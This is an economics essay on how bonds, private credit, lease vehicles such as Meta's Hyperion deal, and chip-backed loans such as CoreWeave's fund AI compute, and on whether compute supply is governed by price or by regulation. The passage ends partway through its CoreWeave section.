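# How the Financing of AI Computing Capacity Affects Whether Supply Is Governed by Price or by Regulation

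## How money, supply and rules interact in AI compute

AI compute is the processing capacity that firms use to train and run artificial intelligence models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and is usually traded by the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. A few very large technology firms own most of the world's AI chips. These firms first paid for the chips out of their own profits, but the sums have grown so large that bondholders, private lenders and governments now supply much of the money.

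How much compute that money buys depends on how easily chips, electricity and building sites can be added. If they are easy to add, more financing increases capacity and eventually lowers the price of GPU-hours. Otherwise, it mostly raises the price of existing supply. The United States also licenses exports of advanced chips, and local authorities decide which data centres can be built, so who gets compute depends on both price and official permission.

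### From chip to rented hour

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes a supply chain centred on chip designers and manufacturers, which depend on specialised suppliers of materials and equipment. Data-centre operators install the chips in racks of servers and connect them to power and networks. Cloud providers then sell AI developers access to the computing capacity.

The stages of the AI compute supply chain differ greatly in how many firms can do the work. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared them on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of firms' squared market shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud services score 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, comes from three firms and scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, which binds memory and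 logic into a working chip, scores 8,100 because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of it. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Even a cloud firm with billions to spend therefore depends on the same few suppliers as its rivals.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that hyperscalers (the largest cloud and technology firms) commonly charge by the GPU-hour at prices they publish online. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, according to the research group Epoch AI. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google also run their own models and products on the chips they rent out, so they have to choose how much capacity to keep. According to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a profit-seeking owner keeps a chip for internal work while that work is worth more than the market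 rent, and otherwise rents it out. The rental price then equals the value of the last GPU-hour the firm keeps for itself.

*Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) points out that providers of computing capacity cannot store unused GPU-hours and sell them later. Compute therefore lacks the inventories that soften the effect of a jump in demand on oil and copper prices, and only the price can adjust until someone installs more chips or moves existing ones from internal use to the rental market.

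### Who pays

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a campus for training AI models that draws 200 megawatts costs about $8.2 billion. The building accounts for $2.2 billion, substations and grid connections for $0.4 billion, and servers and networking for $5.6 billion. Lenders care about this division because the building lasts for decades, while the chips lose most of their value within a few years.

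The simplest way to pay for a data centre is out of operating cash flow, which lets a firm's board approve the next campus without asking any outsider. A corporate bond is nearly as simple, since investors lend to the whole company, which must repay them however any single data centre performs. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Oracle all have investment-grade credit ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh observes that when they rent from a hyperscaler, they in effect rent its creditworthiness too.

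Hyperscalers' cash and bonds no longer cover the full cost of their additional compute. Morgan Stanley, whose estimate Van Nieuwerburgh cites, expects outside capital to fund more than half of the roughly $2.9 trillion this compute will require between 2025 and 2028. Much of that capital goes into leased data centres. A property developer or infrastructure fund builds the data centre, a technology firm leases it, and the owner borrows against the future rent, often 70 to 80% of the site's cost. Private credit funds, which lend directly instead of through a bank or the public bond market, are expected to provide most of the debt.

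A special-purpose vehicle is a company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. Meta sold 80% of its planned Hyperion campus to the private credit firm Blue Owl, and their joint company then borrowed $27 billion against Meta's future rent. Meta rents the campus under a series of four-year leases and can leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves and the site sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must make up the shortfall, a promise known as a residual value guarantee. Lenders thus get something close to a twenty-year commitment, while Meta keeps the debt off its own accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this arrangement adds at least one percentage point to the interest rate.

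Some firms borrow against their chips. These loans are modelled on aircraft leasing, where a lender can repossess a plane and find another airline for it. A GPU ages much faster than a plane, and its resale value depends on what the next generation of chips can do, so a lender has good reason to insist on quick repayment or on the borrower having a long rental contract with a creditworthy customer. In supplier finance, a chip maker invests in a customer, lends to it or guarantees its debts, and the customer buys the chip maker's products. Governments contribute through subsidies, tax exemptions and direct investment. According to Epoch AI, projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies own most of these projects.

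These arrangements change who has a say in whether more capacity is built. When a hyperscaler spends its own cash, its managers decide based on the demand they expect. When the money comes from outside, lenders also assess the rental contract and the chips' resale value, and if they become more cautious, they can stop a project that its sponsor still wants to build.

### How strongly supply responds to price

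Economists measure the response with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one per cent. A convenient curve with a constant elasticity is

Q = κp^η

where Q is the quantity of compute, p its price, κ (kappa) the scale of the industry and η (eta) the elasticity. A small η means a steep curve, on which a large rise in price brings out little extra compute.

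Suppose that demand has an elasticity of 1, so a 1% rise in price cuts the quantity buyers want by 1%, and that supply has an elasticity of η. If buyers then want 50% more at any given price, the price must rise by a factor of 1.5^(1/(1+η)) for supply to equal demand. The quantity rises by that factor raised to the power η. At η = 0.2, the price rises about 40% and the quantity about 7%. At η = 3, the price rises about 11% and the quantity about 36%.

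Demand for compute may well respond less than this to price. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes demand elasticities between 0.2 and 0.7, on the grounds that compute and electricity are a small part of the value of AI services. The table also includes an elasticity of 0.5, which is within that range. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Supply elasticity η | Price rise, demand elasticity 1 | Quantity rise, demand elasticity 1 | Price rise, demand elasticity 0.5 | Quantity rise, demand elasticity 0.5 |
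|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 7% | 78% | 12% |
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 11% | 36% | 12% | 42% |

There seems to be no published estimate of η for AI compute, so modellers pick a value. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, use this curve with η = 1 and then try values from 0.25 to 4. After fifteen years, the same improvement in AI raises consumption by 5.7% at the low end of that range and by 8.0% at the high end. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) makes the supply of AI output proportional to the money invested, so its model cannot represent a supplier who is sold out. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that firms cannot grow by spending more while chips and memory are physically scarce.

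The closest thing to a measurement comes from US manufacturing, where the economists Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar studied how supply becomes less responsive to price as plants fill up. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) reports the slopes from their 2020 working paper, which convert to supply elasticities of about 3.3 for an industry running at its usual level and between 1.6 and 2.2 for one running close to capacity. Compute supply probably also becomes less responsive near capacity, but its elasticities are probably different, because a half-busy factory can add a night shift, while advanced chip plants already run around the clock.

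The value of η also depends on the time period and on whether it measures one buyer's supply or the world's. The stock of chips is nearly fixed within a week but can grow a good deal over three years. A rich buyer can expand quickly by outbidding others even if the world total barely changes, and Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Once such firms hold most of the stock, their growth will depend on total production, which spending increases much more slowly.

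### What a GPU-hour has to earn

Over the long run nobody buys chips to rent out unless the rent covers the cost of owning them. Economists call that cost the user cost. For one chip over one year it is roughly

chip price × (cost of capital + depreciation) + running costs

The user cost of a chip includes the cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders require, and depreciation, which covers both wear and the fall in the chip's market value as better ones arrive. The idea of user cost goes back to the economist Dale Jorgenson in 1963. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI capital in general and notes that under competition the rental price settles at the user cost.

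*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) gives assumptions for calculating the cost of a GPU-hour. A server with eight GPUs costs $285,000, and networking and storage add 18%. The owner recovers this over five years at an interest rate of 9.33%, spends 3.5% of the capital each year on operations, and pays $150 a month for each kilowatt of hosting. If the chips are busy 70% of the time, the cost is about $2.40 per busy GPU-hour, excluding electricity. It falls to $1.90 at 90% and rises to $3.40 at 50%.

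With everything else in these figures held fixed, cutting the interest rate from 9.33% to 6% lowers the hourly cost by about 15 cents, or 6%. Recovering the money over three years instead of five raises it by about 95 cents. A lender's guess about how long a chip will stay useful can therefore affect the hourly cost more than the interest rate the lender charges.

Cheaper finance moves the supply curve outward because owners can offer any given amount of compute at a lower price. How much capacity grows again depends on η, the elasticity of supply. If supply depends on the ratio of price to cost, as in the model in *Burning the Bridge*, a fall in cost has the same effect on supply as an equal rise in price. If the 6% saving applies to the whole cost of supply and the demand elasticity stays at 1, capacity grows by about 5% at η = 3 but only about 1% at η = 0.2. When η is low, renters get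 little of the saving, and most of it goes to whoever owns the scarce input, such as the makers of the gas turbines that power some data centres. The Information reports waits of three to four years for a new turbine, and rising prices and margins at the manufacturer GE Vernova.

Finance can also make the curve flatter, at least for some builders. A small cloud firm that cannot borrow cannot respond to a high rental price. Once lenders accept rental contracts as security, a higher price supports a larger loan and the firm orders more chips. Those orders become capacity only if the supply of chips, power and permits can also expand, and cost is a poor guide to whether it can. Akimitsu shows that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. When the share is tiny, a higher price hardly matters, and the greater risk is not getting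 the input at all. In Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, power infrastructure is about 5% of the cost. Doubling its price would add about 5% to the cost of the project, but without it $5.6 billion of hardware cannot run. Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise concludes from a financial model of data centres that time to power, the wait until chips run on electricity, matters more than energy costs or tax breaks. High-bandwidth memory is also short, and demand is likely to exceed supply for at least three more years, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*.

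The source of the money may also affect how builders react to higher costs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group for technology firms, argues against a tariff on chips and servers in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), which assumes that the tariff raises construction costs by 15.6%. Hyperscalers paying from their own cash would then delay or move about 10% of their planned US building. Developers that rely on debt would delay, move or cancel about 40%, because the extra cost would use up most of the return their shareholders expect. On average, each 1% rise in costs would therefore affect about 0.6% of planned building by the self-funded firms and 2.6% by the indebted ones.

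These are assumptions from an interested party, and they overstate the effect on world supply because they count projects that only move to another country. The reasoning behind the gap is still plausible. If it holds, outside finance makes supply more responsive mainly by letting it fall faster, since a lender can withdraw from a project in weeks, while a new project has to wait years for power.

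### Price and permission

Writers on AI governance often contrast a market frame with a state frame. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes a market frame in which owners exchange data, models and compute under property and contract, and a state frame in which a regulator imposes binding rules. He adds shared resources under collective control, which include some public computing programmes but little of the commercial stock. One can apply the distinction between market and state to compute by testing what governs the last unit supplied. Suppose a prospective user offers 10% more. If the offer brings a new chip into service or wins an existing one from someone else, price governs that unit. If the user still gets nothing because an official has refused, regulation governs it.

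The test can give different results at different points in the same market. An export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a given country or user, determines who may bid, but the highest bidder among those allowed still wins. For example, China refines about 99% of the world's primary supply of gallium, a metal that chip makers need in small amounts. It put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned them to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu records that the price outside China then rose sharply. The rule fixed how much gallium left China, and buyers elsewhere competed for what was available.

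Some allocation is governed by neither price nor regulation. A supplier with a full order book may choose among its customers, and Google has to divide its chips between its own researchers, its products and its cloud clients. Supply that barely grows when prices rise is not, on its own, a sign of regulation either. A shortage of memory chips limits everyone who wants them, regardless of government policy.

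A government can intervene in the market for compute through price or quantity. Price instruments, such as taxes, fees and subsidies, change what compute costs and let the quantity adjust. Quantity instruments, such as caps, quotas, licences and moratoriums, limit who may have how much, and the price adjusts in response. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each is the better choice under uncertainty.

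The effects of a tax or a cap also depend on η, as the curve from the earlier example shows. With a demand elasticity of 1, a tax that adds 10% to the cost of supply reduces capacity by about 7% at η = 3 and by less than 2% at η = 0.2. Where supply is steep, the tax mainly raises revenue. A cap that cuts the quantity by 10% raises the price to users by about 11% in either case, but the value of a permit differs. That value is the gap between what users will pay for the last unit and what suppliers would accept for it, and it is about 15% of the original price at η = 3 and about 52% at η = 0.2. The state collects the gap if it auctions the permits, permit holders collect it if the state gives them away, and smugglers collect it if enforcement is weak.

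### Why compute looks easy to regulate

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. It compared compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and identified four properties that make compute useful to a regulator. Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw large amounts of power. It is excludable because an official can stop a shipment of chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. It is quantifiable because engineers can count chips and rate their speed. Finally, very few companies produce it, so a government that can influence one or two of them can influence the world's supply.

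The argument depends in part on a low η. Sastry and colleagues call the supply chain highly inelastic, with high barriers to entry and output that is difficult to increase quickly. This slowness frustrates investors but helps an export-control agency, because a country cut off from the main suppliers cannot soon replace them. Sastry and colleagues also concede that the supply chain's concentration could change, which would change the scope for control. They would exempt small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy.

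One objection is that outside finance will give regulators more owners to watch, in more countries, if it lets anyone with a rental contract and a lender build a data centre. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that ownership of the infrastructure is already spreading across a broad set of investors. Epoch AI counts dozens of neoclouds (newer firms, such as CoreWeave, that specialise in renting out AI chips) in addition to the state-backed projects.

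Control of AI chips has become more concentrated even as the money for them has come from more places. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Both trends can hold because Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that controls them, even where outside investors own part of the site. A regulator needs to reach the operator, who can switch machines off, much more than a pension fund that holds the bonds. However, the estimate stops at the end of 2025, and a few large new operators could reverse the trend towards concentration. That would weaken the case for rules that depend on inspecting every data centre more than the case for controls on chip sales, because the new operators would still buy from the same manufacturers.

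Regulators who know who operates the chips may still not know who uses them. Some proposals would require cloud firms to check their customers' identities and watch for dangerous work. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports objections that identity checks conflict with privacy rules, as well as doubts that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially workable. Export controls face the same problem, because a Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one from a cloud provider abroad. Epoch AI's ownership figures would count that chip as the provider's.

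## The largest cloud firms: from their own cash to borrowed money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle increased their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips) from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that they will spend over $800 billion in 2026, more than the cash their operations will bring in.

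For most of this period the largest cloud firms hardly needed to borrow. They sold an average of about $28 billion of bonds a year from 2021 to 2024, according to Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that they paid cash because it saved time, allowing them to start on a site before their rivals.

The five firms' bond sales jumped to $121 billion in 2025, and the firms sold another $170 billion by the middle of 2026. Oracle raised $18 billion and Meta $30 billion in September and October 2025 alone, according to The Star's *Five debt hotspots in the AI data centre boom* (2025). *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, dates the turning point to the third quarter of 2025, when America's largest technology firms first spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations.

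The firms could have sold new shares instead. In *Financing the AI boom*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements (an institution owned by central banks), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) argue that volatile valuations make selling shares a slow and expensive way to raise money, and that new shares dilute existing owners' stakes. Debt spreads the cost of a data centre over the years in which it earns money.

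Figures for 2025 in Wolf Street's *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex* (2026) show that the five firms started from very different positions.

| Firm | Operating cash flow, 2025 | Cash and short-term investments, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $165 billion | $127 billion |
| Amazon | $139 billion | $126 billion |
| Microsoft | $136 billion | $95 billion |
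| Meta | $115 billion | $82 billion |
| Oracle | $20 billion | $16 billion |

### Cash flow in the third quarter of 2026

Amazon's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, even though operating cash flow had grown 29% to $168.3 billion.

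*The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) puts Amazon's operating cash flow for the September quarter at $42.4 billion and its purchases of property and equipment at $77.3 billion. Amazon's own releases are consistent with that gap of about $35 billion. Its twelve-month cash outflow grew by $34.8 billion, from $7.6 billion in the year to June to $42.4 billion in the year to September. That annual outflow equals the quarter's operating cash flow only by coincidence.

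D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Alphabet spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the same quarter. Moltzen puts Alphabet's free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion, which implies that its operations brought in about $42 billion. He also reports that Oracle spent $28.5 billion and had operating cash flow of $23.1 billion, but he does not state the period.

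Early in the year, Wall Street estimates for AI-related investment-grade bonds in 2026 centred on $300 billion, according to the Dallas Fed (2026). By autumn, the rating agency S&P expected the leading cloud firms to sell more than $400 billion of bonds. Between 29 October and 5 November, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed $50 billion and €15 billion. The Chinese article *When Tech Giants Become "Shadow Banks"* (Ji, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to raise up to $80 billion secured on the hardware it buys, and that S&P lowered its outlook for Meta from stable to negative on 30 October, citing uncertainty about capital expenditure and free cash flow.

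### Builders borrow while chipmakers save

*Hyperscalers' Financing of the AI Investment Boom*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published on 19 November 2026, follows ten large US technology companies from 2018 to early 2026: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Intel, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. It separates the firms that build data centres from those that make semiconductors. *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives these quarterly averages for late 2024 to mid-2026.

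| | Data-centre builders | Chipmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $197.5 billion | $41.0 billion |
| Investment | $196.4 billion | $22.7 billion |
| Net borrowing | $30.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| Payouts to shareholders, share of operating cash flow | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| Added to cash, share of operating cash flow | 2.2% | 5.7% |

In the earlier comparison period, the builders borrowed only $3.2 billion a quarter and paid out 27.1% of their operating cash flow. EconoTimes dates that period to 2012–2018, which conflicts with the paper's 2018 start, so the recent averages are more reliable than the size of the change.

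The builders' investment took all but about $1 billion of their operating cash flow each quarter. They also paid shareholders about $27 billion and added about $4 billion to their cash. Borrowing covered almost exactly these two amounts. On average, the builders could have paid for their data centres without borrowing until mid-2026 by suspending dividends and share buybacks. Amazon could not have closed its third-quarter gap that way, because it already returned little to its shareholders. The Economist's *Who will pay for the trillion-dollar tech boom* described them as "starved of returns" in 2025.

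Much of the builders' spending becomes the chipmakers' revenue. After their own investment, the chipmakers had about $18 billion left each quarter, which they used to repay debt, return money to shareholders and save. A lack of money at these firms is therefore unlikely to cause any chip shortage. Nvidia and Broadcom design chips that TSMC manufactures, so neither company can turn spare cash directly into new production lines.

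### How Meta's Hyperion deal works

The St. Louis paper excludes off-balance-sheet commitments such as future leases. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls such obligations "shadow borrowing" because they resemble debt but mostly stay off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. The best-known case is Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which Meta will lease from a company it owns jointly with Blue Owl. Fortune (2025) called the project's $27 billion bond sale the largest private-debt offering ever.

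findvalue23, in *Study*, an investor's analysis of the deal, explains that the joint company, Beignet, owns a second company, Laidley, which will own the finished campus. Beignet issued the bonds, and the buyers included the asset managers PIMCO and BlackRock. S&P rated them A+, a solid investment grade that reflects Meta's backing. They nevertheless yielded 6.58%, which Fortune considered closer to the yield on high-risk "junk" bonds.

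The $27 billion probably covers the site but not the computers, which Meta would have to finance separately. Bisnow, a property news service, puts the campus's initial capacity at 2 gigawatts, equal to ten of the 200-megawatt campuses that Van Nieuwerburgh priced. Ten such campuses would cost about $26 billion for buildings and power, and another $56 billion for servers and networking.

Rent starts on 1 June 2029 and runs for up to five four-year periods. If construction is late, Meta must still pay in full, although it receives credits that it recovers gradually. Meta also covers construction costs beyond 105% of the budget, so Blue Owl's funds and the bondholders carry little of the usual construction risk.

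Leases of this kind usually last at least ten years. According to findvalue23, splitting twenty years into shorter periods helps Meta avoid treating the whole commitment as debt. Meta has stated that its residual value guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, so it applies at each of the four points where Meta could leave early. The payment is capped. Accounting rules require Meta to record the guarantee as a liability only if a payout is probable (Doble 2026, *$27 Billion in Off-Balance-Sheet Exposure Lives in a Footnote*).

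Suppose, using invented figures, that Meta leaves when Beignet still owes $22 billion, the guaranteed value is also $22 billion, and Meta's payment is capped at $15 billion. If the campus sells for $12 billion, Meta pays $10 billion and the bondholders recover everything. If it sells for $5 billion, Meta pays the full $15 billion and the bondholders lose $2 billion. The owners (Blue Owl's funds and Meta itself) get nothing back in either case. If Meta instead stays through a slump, it pays rent on capacity it may not need, and the investors lose nothing.

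The guarantee therefore costs Meta more as data centres lose value, which discourages it from leaving in a slump. Even if it did leave, the buildings and their power supply would remain, and a new owner could offer them at a lower rent. A fall in the price of compute would do little to reduce Hyperion's capacity once built.

### Why builders may ignore a fall in rents

A firm that builds only to rent out chips should stop building when it expects the rent to fall below the cost of owning them. Hyperscalers have reason to continue because they keep many chips for internal work that is worth more to them than the rent, and because they expect long-term advantages from size. According to the Chinese report *Cash Flow "Burned Through"! Amazon's Earnings Call* (Bao, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was building a long-term platform, not renting out data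 centres for the short term, and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

Long contracts weaken the link further. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had $578 billion of unfulfilled orders, or about three years of sales at its current rate. Ji reports that Anthropic alone has committed to spend more than $100 billion with AWS over ten years. A drop in the hourly price of GPUs does not change what such a customer has already promised to pay. It matters when the contract comes up for renewal, or if the customer runs out of money. The second is a real possibility. FactSet (2026) identifies the whole group's dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic as a weakness.

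Amazon's spending in 2026 is consistent with a weak response to price but does not prove one, because demand was strong throughout and a firm that followed the market price closely would have expanded too. The company planned $200 billion of capital expenditure in February, raised the figure to $220 billion in July and kept it there in October despite the cash outflow. It expects a significant increase in 2027. Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year, and that customers were "gobbling it up". A long fall in rents while customers left capacity idle would test how strongly Amazon responds to price, but the company has not yet faced one.

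Amazon's accounts also suggest that a very large buyer can turn money into capacity within a year or two. Its purchases of property and equipment, which include robots and satellites, rose from $108 billion in the year to June 2025 to $173 billion in the year to June 2026. AWS's annual sales growth rose from 20% in the third quarter of 2025 to 39% a year later. Extra capacity probably explains much of that acceleration, though higher prices and sales of other cloud services could have contributed. Amazon may have gained some of the capacity by outbidding others for the same chips.

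### Whether bondholders now set the pace

Economists use the term "pecking order" for the tendency of firms to spend their own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares only as a last resort. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) applies the idea to the largest cloud firms. A rise in bond yields barely affected these firms while their own cash covered every project, but it should reduce how much they build once the next project depends on borrowed money.

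Some history supports the first half of that argument. US business investment kept rising through 2022 and 2023 while the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, and Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (2026) notes that economists attribute this to the AI boom. But those years came before the hyperscalers turned to borrowing, so they provide little evidence of how the firms will react now.

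Some in the bond market also think that bondholders set the pace. Brill (2026) argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine how fast the AI revolution proceeds. He runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, so he has a professional interest in bond investors being seen as important. The Swiss bank UBS similarly expected, in *AI growth intact despite rising debt funding*, that rising risk premiums would stop managers from borrowing too much.

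If they are right, borrowing should slow when credit spreads widen. A credit spread is the extra yield that investors demand for lending to a company instead of to a safe government. Between 1 September and 14 November 2025, spreads rose by 0.48 percentage points for Oracle, 0.15 for Meta and 0.10 for Alphabet, according to Fortune (2025). Li Chang, a director at S&P, told Ji that the leading cloud firms' spreads kept widening until July 2026, though spreads across the technology sector remained low. Over the same months the firms borrowed more than ever. Li linked the wider spreads to the growing supply of the firms' bonds, which means that borrowing was raising spreads more than it was being limited by them.

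This is partly because an extra percentage point on $400 billion of new bonds costs $4 billion a year, less than 1% of the five firms' operating cash flow in 2025. An executive who expects AI to reshape the company is unlikely to cancel a data-center campus over that amount. Lenders could have a much larger effect by refusing to lend or by demanding that a firm protect its credit rating.

Oracle is closest to that point. FactSet reports that by July 2026 S&P had cut Oracle's rating to the lowest investment grade, while the other hyperscalers were still far from a downgrade that would trouble them. A further cut would put Oracle's bonds off limits to many funds. The price of insuring them has also risen. In July 2024 a buyer of five-year protection on $10 million of Oracle's debt received about $260,000 up front. By the end of November 2026 a buyer of the same protection paid about $1 million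 up front, plus $100,000 a year. Oracle could still borrow, but at a higher rate than Meta. It sold bonds due in 2046 at an interest rate of 8.65%, against 7.35% for Meta's bonds due in the same year.

So the forecast that bondholders will control the pace is plausible, but the record to November 2026 does not yet support it. The general level of interest rates may matter as much as the spread. Even Microsoft, the strongest of the three borrowers whose rates Moltzen compares, had to pay 6.15%. Mark Zandi, chief economist of the rating agency Moody's, has warned that AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if rates stay this high for more than a quarter or two.

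### The case that earnings still cover the debt

Many investors regard the borrowing as manageable. In late 2025, UBS estimated that operating cash flow would pay for 80 to 90% of the firms' planned capital expenditure. That December, Fortune (2025) reported a forecast that operating cash flow would reach $1.1 trillion by 2029, while capital expenditure would be only $632 billion. Oracle was the exception, with free cash flow forecast to stay negative until 2029. However, capital expenditure is already set to pass $800 billion in 2026, well above the forecast for 2029.

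There is still strong evidence that the firms can pay their debts. Across the ten companies in the St. Louis study, debt fell from nearly 30% of assets in 2023 to about 25% in early 2026, while the share at other listed US companies stayed near 34%. Amazon paid $1.7 billion of interest on its debt in the year to June 2026, about 1% of its operating cash flow. That figure excludes interest that accountants add to the cost of unfinished buildings. But even at 6.5% a year, interest on the $67 billion of long-term debt that Amazon raised in the first half of 2026 would take less than 3% of its operating cash flow.

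Some of the other reassuring figures deserve less weight. Amazon's net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, and such gains do not provide cash to pay interest. Growth in assets is also weak evidence of safety when the assets are chips. State Street, another asset manager, warns that firms are issuing ten- or twenty-year bonds to buy GPUs that may be obsolete in three to five years.

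A firm that can easily repay its debts may still depend on lenders to fund its next project. Amazon's $126 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025 would cover less than a year of deficits at the September quarter's rate. If lenders stopped lending, Amazon would probably remain solvent but would have to build much less.

In the Bank for International Settlements study, Aldasoro and colleagues found that private lenders charged AI-related companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers. Yet share prices implied exceptional future profits for AI. Either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were expecting too much. The loans averaged $169 million, though, and went to a broad group of AI, data and cloud companies, so this comparison is more relevant to smaller borrowers than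 to Microsoft or Amazon.

### A few large firms to regulate

So few firms issue so much of the debt that a government could change the market by making an informal request to their finance directors, before anyone drafted a rule. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has suggested that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones because he was concerned about the effect on the market for government debt. Patterson and Mallaby discuss his suggestion in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*

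The same concentration makes it harder for governments to confront the firms. S&P attributes about half of US private-sector growth over the past year to technology and AI. The Star cites a JP Morgan estimate that AI-linked companies make up 14% of the bank's investment-grade bond index, more than US banks. Aldasoro and colleagues calculate that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended. So a regulator who stopped construction would face objections from bondholders and finance ministries as well as the firms. Parts of the government are also customers. Amazon has committed up to $1 billion in cloud credits to speed up the US intelligence agencies' move to its cloud.

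A modest tax on chips would probably do little to change these firms' plans while they have strong cash flow and strategic reasons to build. It would have more effect on a firm like Oracle, which has less room to absorb the cost. A cap on the number of chips would constrain all five firms however they paid for the chips.

Financial rules could affect data center construction without mentioning AI. If accounting standards required Meta to record the Hyperion guarantee in full, Meta would report more debt and might sign fewer such deals. Limits on that debt would be harder to enforce than rules on the chips. Meta alone will operate the chips, whereas a financial supervisor would have to trace the risk through Beignet and Blue Owl's funds to every investor that bought the bonds.

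## CoreWeave: loans secured on chips and the fall in its bonds in October 2026

CoreWeave rents out Nvidia chips and has borrowed heavily to buy them because, unlike Amazon or Alphabet, it has no older business that brings in spare cash. It grew from three data centres to 51 in four years (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*). In the third quarter of 2026, its interest costs reached $846 million, about four times its operating income (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Investors' loss of confidence in its bonds that October is the best test so far of whether lenders can limit the supply of AI compute.

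### How a loan secured on chips works

Each deal starts when a customer, such as Microsoft or Meta, signs a contract to rent a cluster of chips. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to own the chips and collect the rent. Lenders then advance the subsidiary a set share of the equipment's cost, known as the advance rate, and CoreWeave supplies the rest. At an advance rate of 70%, $1 billion of equipment requires a $700 million loan and $300 million from CoreWeave.

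CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to US securities regulators for the first quarter, describes a loan of this kind from March 2026. Lenders committed up to $8.5 billion to a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, which can draw the money until June 2027 and must repay all of it by March 2032. How much it can draw depends on the price of the equipment and on its expected income relative to interest and repayments. The subsidiary must keep about three months of debt payments and running costs in reserve. The agreement also restricts its other borrowing, asset sales and dividends to the parent. If it defaults, the lenders have first claim on the chips and on the subsidiary itself.

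The customer pays into an account that belongs to the deal, and the lenders take what they are due before the parent receives anything. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compares the repayment clauses in seven such loans. Two of the older loans require CoreWeave to repay fast enough that the contracts' expected income stays at least 1.4 times the remaining interest and principal. If the contracts will bring in another $1.4 billion, the remaining payments can total at most $1 billion. A separate test limits the debt to a share of the chips' depreciated cost, and CoreWeave must make the larger of the repayments that the two tests require. The four newest loans follow a monthly repayment schedule fixed at signing.

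Under one of the older agreements, CoreWeave's repayments also stay the same if a customer negotiates a lower price or a shorter contract, unless the lenders agree to change them. Without that agreement, CoreWeave has to cover the shortfall from other sources.

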